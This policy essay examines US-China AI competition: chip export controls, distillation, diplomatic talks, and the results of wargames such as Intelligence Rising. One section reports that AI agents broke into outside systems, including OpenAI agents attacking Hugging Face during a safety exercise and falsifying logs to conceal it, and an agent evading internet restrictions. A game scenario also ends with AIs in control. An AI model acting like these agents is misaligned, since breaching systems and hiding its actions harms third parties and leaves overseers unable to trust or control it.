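American controls on chip exports have loosened in some places and tightened in others. China may now buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, and the American government takes a quarter of the revenue. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent better chips in foreign data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took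 effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with all the chips they wanted. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) says the controls have left China short of computing power, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". The effect on China's AI models is much less obvious. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. One of them, Zhipu, released a model in February 2026 that works with chips from China's Huawei and scored just behind the leading American models on popular coding tests. Asia Society estimates that the gap has shrunk to two or three months. The controls have probably made Chinese AI scarcer and more expensive to run, but done less to keep China's best models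 far behind.

They may also have made China more determined to do without American chips. In an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. However, he has an interest in suggesting that the chips he allows China to buy are doing no harm. Braut-Hegghammer similarly argues that Israel's bombing of Osirak made Iraq more determined to develop nuclear weapons.

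The United States can't run export controls alone. Two CNAS analysts, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, want it to focus on chipmaking machines, because that would limit Chinese chip production for years. The Dutch company ASML is a leading maker of these machines. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that in November the Dutch foreign minister said his own country should decide on its export controls and that an American bill to tighten them should not pass. The Netherlands is an American ally and would be a founding member of Forethought's proposed AGI project, yet it was unwilling to let the United States decide how hard to press China.

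China has responded with economic measures of its own. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Beijing blocked Meta from buying a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. In September, American officials were still asking China to resume shipments of rare earths and other critical minerals. After the 16 November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

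Four years of chip controls have led to protests, bargaining and restrictions on trade, but no publicly known Chinese attack on an American AI data centre. This favours the view that rivals compete rather than attack, but it isn't a severe test, because chip controls hurt slowly and have left China close enough to keep trying to catch up.

### Copying the leader's models

Chinese developers can also get around the controls through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. CNAS calls distillation adversarial when the developer gains access to the better model without permission. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House later accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

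Older methods such as spying also persist. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with Chinese businesses.

Distillation gives a rival less than stolen model weights would. It transfers only some of a model's skills, so it helps a rival stay close behind the leader but does little to help it overtake. It also requires querying the model, so it doesn't work on a model that only its owner can use.

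The American government has done little in response. Remler found in June that no Chinese AI developer had faced American sanctions of any kind since 2024. The Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. Officials would probably have reacted more strongly if they believed that each stolen skill brought China closer to permanent supremacy.

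As Mueller suggested, a follower that can copy the leader has a reason to leave it alone, but copying also gives the leader a reason to sell and reveal less.

### When AI agents broke into outside systems

During 2026 the leading companies lost control of some of their AI agents, one of the two dangers that MAIM's proponents expect to provoke sabotage. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

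Governments responded as regulators. Australia opened an inquiry into OpenAI, whose agent had entered the country's own systems. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley began investigating the Hugging Face breach, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed a broader investigation into the leading laboratories. Axios reported that the commission's investigation started before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it can't be counted as a reaction to the breach.

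None of these governments appears to have treated the incidents as hostile acts by the United States. That is reassuring about how friendly states handle small accidents, but Australia is an ally, and a health portal is far less sensitive than a nuclear command system. If an American agent had entered a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, the first response would have been very unlikely to be an inquiry.

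### The companies' pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

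The companies committed only to the step that each could take alone. Evaluators embedded in a company could help its competitors trust it, provided the evaluators were free to report what they found, but they don't oblige anyone to slow down. That would take coordination on pace, which every company near the frontier would have to agree to, including Zuckerberg's and those in China.

OpenAI gave up more in its other decisions that month. It paused the training of its most capable models after one of its agents evaded restrictions on internet access, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved a model planned for October. OpenAI acted because it was worried about its own AI, without first getting a promise from its competitors. A leading company may therefore slow down when it sees a danger in its own AI, though the rewritten Anthropic policy suggests it would be reluctant to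 do so for a danger that everyone shares.

Trump was less enthusiastic. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. At the November summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Days later Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a ban.

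### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments had discussed AI very little with each other before 2026. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but not much followed. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to begin talks on AI. Bessent said then that one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". The two countries can agree on that danger without discussing each other.

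The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to say "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The name is therefore not evidence that either government expects superintelligence soon.

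According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the US and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would have to share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

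With a working communication channel, the United States could tell China that a runaway AI agent was an accident before China decided it was an attack. China might not believe the explanation, since a government that had launched a real attack would say the same thing.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two sides set the next session for 27 November.

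In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called on both countries to always keep AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both governments kept the agreement, a president could still order an AI-designed attack that disarmed the other side.

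Statements from the same week showed that the talks had done little to reduce the competition. Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and then added that "whoever wins SI wins". On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", but he still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026). Chinese officials could choose which of these statements to believe. Colby could easily have said what he did even if it were untrue. Trump's statement was more alarming because he had no obvious reason to make it unless he meant it.

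### Whether the two governments act as if the winner takes all

Trump's policies don't fit his remark, which suggests that second place is worth nothing. A government that believed this would hardly sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, its only serious competitor, for a share of the revenue. Trump has also suggested that China might buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, which makes sense only if he expects the race to still be going on then.

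China's leaders also do not act as if they believe a permanent American victory is near. If they thought they had two years to avoid subjection, they would probably buy every chip they could get. Instead, China has ordered few chips while it builds up its own industry, a strategy that takes many years to produce results.

Other explanations are possible. American policy may reflect a dispute between departments more than a considered view of AI, since Bessent complained publicly about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some of Nvidia's chips. Beijing may fear that the United States would cut off or tamper with chips that China had come to depend on. But the simplest reading is that both governments consider AI extremely important and neither is acting as though the other is about to become a singleton.

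The record can't settle the dispute about sabotage, because MAIM predicts what a government would do if it expected a rival to gain permanent supremacy, and no government has visibly been in that position. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel in the autumn that China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He was explaining why cooperation is difficult, but this is also a reason why China has had no need to consider more desperate measures. Its conduct so far therefore doesn't show what it would do if it stopped believing it could catch up.

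## What players do in simulated AI races

Researchers can use tabletop exercises to see what people do when they imagine that a rival is months away from permanent supremacy. Players act as governments or companies, and a facilitator tells them what their choices lead to. Root had to assume how each country would value its options, whereas the players decide this themselves, often in a hurry.

### Two Moonshots

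The published exercise closest to the one that CNAS recommended to Washington is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The players acted as the American president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, they learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claimed that it had already reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

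The exercise is part of a larger series. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with players from government, research and industry. The players spent more than 1,400 hours in total on the series, which implies about 13 players per run.

Players in Two Moonshots often recommended competing harder, with more capital investment and looser energy regulations. Some saw a case for giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how much further to go. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's danger to humanity favoured speeding up American work or countering China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the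 American advantage for an understanding with China.

This last result fits poorly with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of losing control of AI to push states towards sabotage, but here it pushed people towards a deal. However, the players had something to trade, since an American company claimed to have AGI already. A government far behind might have reasoned differently. Also, a player who already distrusted China might both expect a lasting first-mover advantage and want a tough response, without the expectation causing the preference.

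In their main findings, Predd and colleagues describe tendencies without giving vote counts. The phrase "actions to counter China's AI progress" could mean anything from tighter chip controls to sabotage. Nobody played China, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would have responded.

Before choosing a response, the players had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the company's claim. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an AGI would bring a lasting advantage. So even players who had received the intelligence in a clear briefing faced Arnold's observability problem.

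### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the AI race game Intelligence Rising, held from September 2020 to July 2024. A typical session had 8 to 12 players in four teams representing the American government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent.

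Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two political actions and divides its research effort, and it may keep its choices secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, rolling dice where the outcome is uncertain. A team can win by developing the game's most advanced AI, which is roughly AGI, but a final dice roll decides whether that AI is safe. A government can also win by accumulating enough military, cyber or political power.

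| What players did | How often | What tended to come before it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raced each other | Almost always, when research was public | Each could see the others' progress |
| Teams stole models or algorithms | One of the most common events in all the games | One side had better AI and the other had better hackers |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the more recent games | Computing power had become scarce and contested |
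| The runner-up attacked the leader's project | "Quite a few" games | The leader seemed about to deploy its AI |
| Teams agreed to slow down or build AI together | A few games | Governments had taken charge of their companies or gone into partnership with them |
| A team delayed its finished AI because of safety concerns | Never | The facilitator had offered the choice in almost every game |

Theft was among the players' favourite moves. Teams that had neglected security often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their best work. Theft also kept races close, and several teams often finished their AI in the same final turn. These results give little support to the idea of a single winner, even though the game was designed around decisive AI.

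The attackers were usually a government and a company from the same country, acting together. In a typical case, China and Tencent learned from publications or spies that Alphabet was close to success, and launched a cyber operation to halt the project or steal it. Players seemed to feel that cyberattacks broke fewer rules than military force. Some games still ended in open fighting, and a few ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

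When two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, China sometimes attacked because it thought they were being reckless. Players therefore acted on both of the fears on which MAIM relies, that a rival will dominate them and that it will be reckless. Military conflict also destroyed safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush, outcomes that MAIM's proponents would like to avoid.

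After watching these games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues became much more worried about a war over AI. They think the runner-up feels justified in attacking if no treaty guarantees its independence after the leader succeeds. They now consider an agreement to protect both democratic and non-democratic governments critical to a good outcome, and are more willing to accept a Chinese victory on those terms. Such an agreement is close to what Patell and Guest want from a promise of restraint. But players on both sides found it hard to accept that the other's form of government would last indefinitely.

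The few agreements to slow down were fragile. After the teams signed one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and could make cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Talks that began only in the last turns mostly failed for lack of time. Pauses that began before anyone had reached AGI often led to better results.

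Seizing Taiwan's factories set American companies back but didn't stop them. It sometimes helped China, if China could restart production, and it made the rest of the game more dangerous.

### How one agreement fell apart

In an online game that Gruetzemacher ran for five people, an agreement broke down and nuclear war followed. After six years of game time, the US and Chinese governments had agreed with Alphabet and Tencent to stop most research on more capable AI. Meanwhile, China had built a large lead in cyber power. This alarmed the American players because, under the rules, a team won outright if it stayed three points ahead of everyone else for a round. They agreed to ignore Alphabet's development of cyberweapons.

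Alphabet went further and openly pursued AGI. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers, and a new American president retaliated with nuclear weapons. China still gained a decisive strategic advantage through its cyber forces. It spent years checking its AI, then deployed it to establish communist rule over the world.

One side's secret build-up gave the other a reason to cheat, and the cheating gave the first a reason to attack. But two of the crucial moves depended on how the game was run. Alphabet's player wanted to work in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked. China's player was considering only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned that other countries would condone military force.

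One of the American players realised too late that another team's victory would have been better than disaster for everyone, much as Vladimir_Nesov had argued in 2009. The player had felt that acting on this would spoil a fun, competitive game.

### The AI Futures exercises

The team behind AI 2027, a forecast in which AI advances very rapidly, runs its own exercises. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one. He began by rolling dice to determine the AI's goals. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable.

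Two other AI Futures games differed mainly in which government understood the danger. In one, an unusually competent and worried American administration led an international agreement to pause AI. China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because the likely alternative was an American victory. The pause held, and humans easily kept control.

In the other game, China was the competent and worried government, and it considered American dominance as unacceptable as extinction. It closely resembled the onlooker in DanArmak's scenario, except that it had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. It tried to negotiate a pause but failed, and the AIs ended up in control. The United States was ahead and not very interested in a pause, and China had little to offer it. Even Brazil wouldn't support the proposal, because it was afraid to oppose the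 Americans.

At one point in this game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan even more important, because a month's output from its factories was now larger relative to the remaining supply of chips. A government that bombs data centres may therefore start a fight over the factories that make replacement chips.

One of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. Two games can't settle whether that's true, but they do suggest that a leader can obtain a pause much more easily than a follower can, because the leader is the one giving something up. A follower has to find other leverage, and sabotage is an obvious option.

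### How much the games prove

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overstates the evidence when it says that Intelligence Rising validates the growing alarm about runaway competition. The frequencies come mostly from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game, decided the results of players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 games. "Quite a few" attacks might mean eight or 20. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

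Small samples are normal in this field. The specialists writing in War on the Rocks found that most games described as analytic lacked adequate statistics and enough control runs. Six runs of Two Moonshots are too few to establish how often any outcome would happen. If an exercise had a 30% chance of ending in an attack, six independent runs would still have a 12% chance of producing none.

In 43 games, no team delayed its AI for safety. That is unlikely to be luck, but a bias common to all the games could explain it, and playing the same game more times wouldn't remove that bias.

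The choice of players may have influenced the results. Of the 43 games, five were held at conferences, all of them meetings of effective altruists, a community much concerned with AI risk. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, while eight were held entirely online. Westerners therefore often played the Chinese government, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many players were more comfortable in Western roles. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. This may be right, but it shows what the players think of China, and Chinese leaders may see the danger and their options quite differently.

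Facilitators introduce assumptions too. The TIME report *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which may be a sensible assumption. Real export controls have been less complete, and in four years they have brought protests and bargaining.

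The rules of Intelligence Rising also encourage a confrontation at the end. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in 2019, partly to make players consider fast progress, though they now think the real pace has been surprisingly similar. Each turn covers two years, so power shifts in large jumps, and Powell's work suggests that states adjust more peacefully to a series of small shifts. The game also stops soon after somebody deploys the most advanced AI, so an attacker doesn't have to live with the consequences and the winner has no time to use a monopoly against its rivals. The games therefore can't test Burdette and Demelash's claim about monopolies.

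Players don't lose their cities or their jobs when they lose a game, which probably makes them more reckless than real leaders. But many of the people who played Intelligence Rising already worried about AI safety and might cooperate more than a typical government would. It is unclear which bias is larger. The failure to delay is more troubling because even people who knew the arguments for caution went ahead when they thought they could win.

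The players' reasoning is some of the best evidence from these games. Writers in War on the Rocks argue that a game can reveal how and why people decide, particularly if they discuss it afterwards. Girven likewise describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". In both Two Moonshots and Intelligence Rising, players who made aggressive choices tended to do so because they believed that whoever came first would gain a decisive advantage. RAND's result is more useful here because its players could argue about whether that advantage existed, whereas Intelligence Rising builds much of it into the rules.

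A better test would give the same crisis to many groups, telling half of them that the first AGI brings a permanent lead and the other half that rivals will catch up within two years. If the first half attacked much more often, the belief in a permanent lead would probably be the cause. The test would need Chinese players to show whether that belief has the same effect in Beijing.
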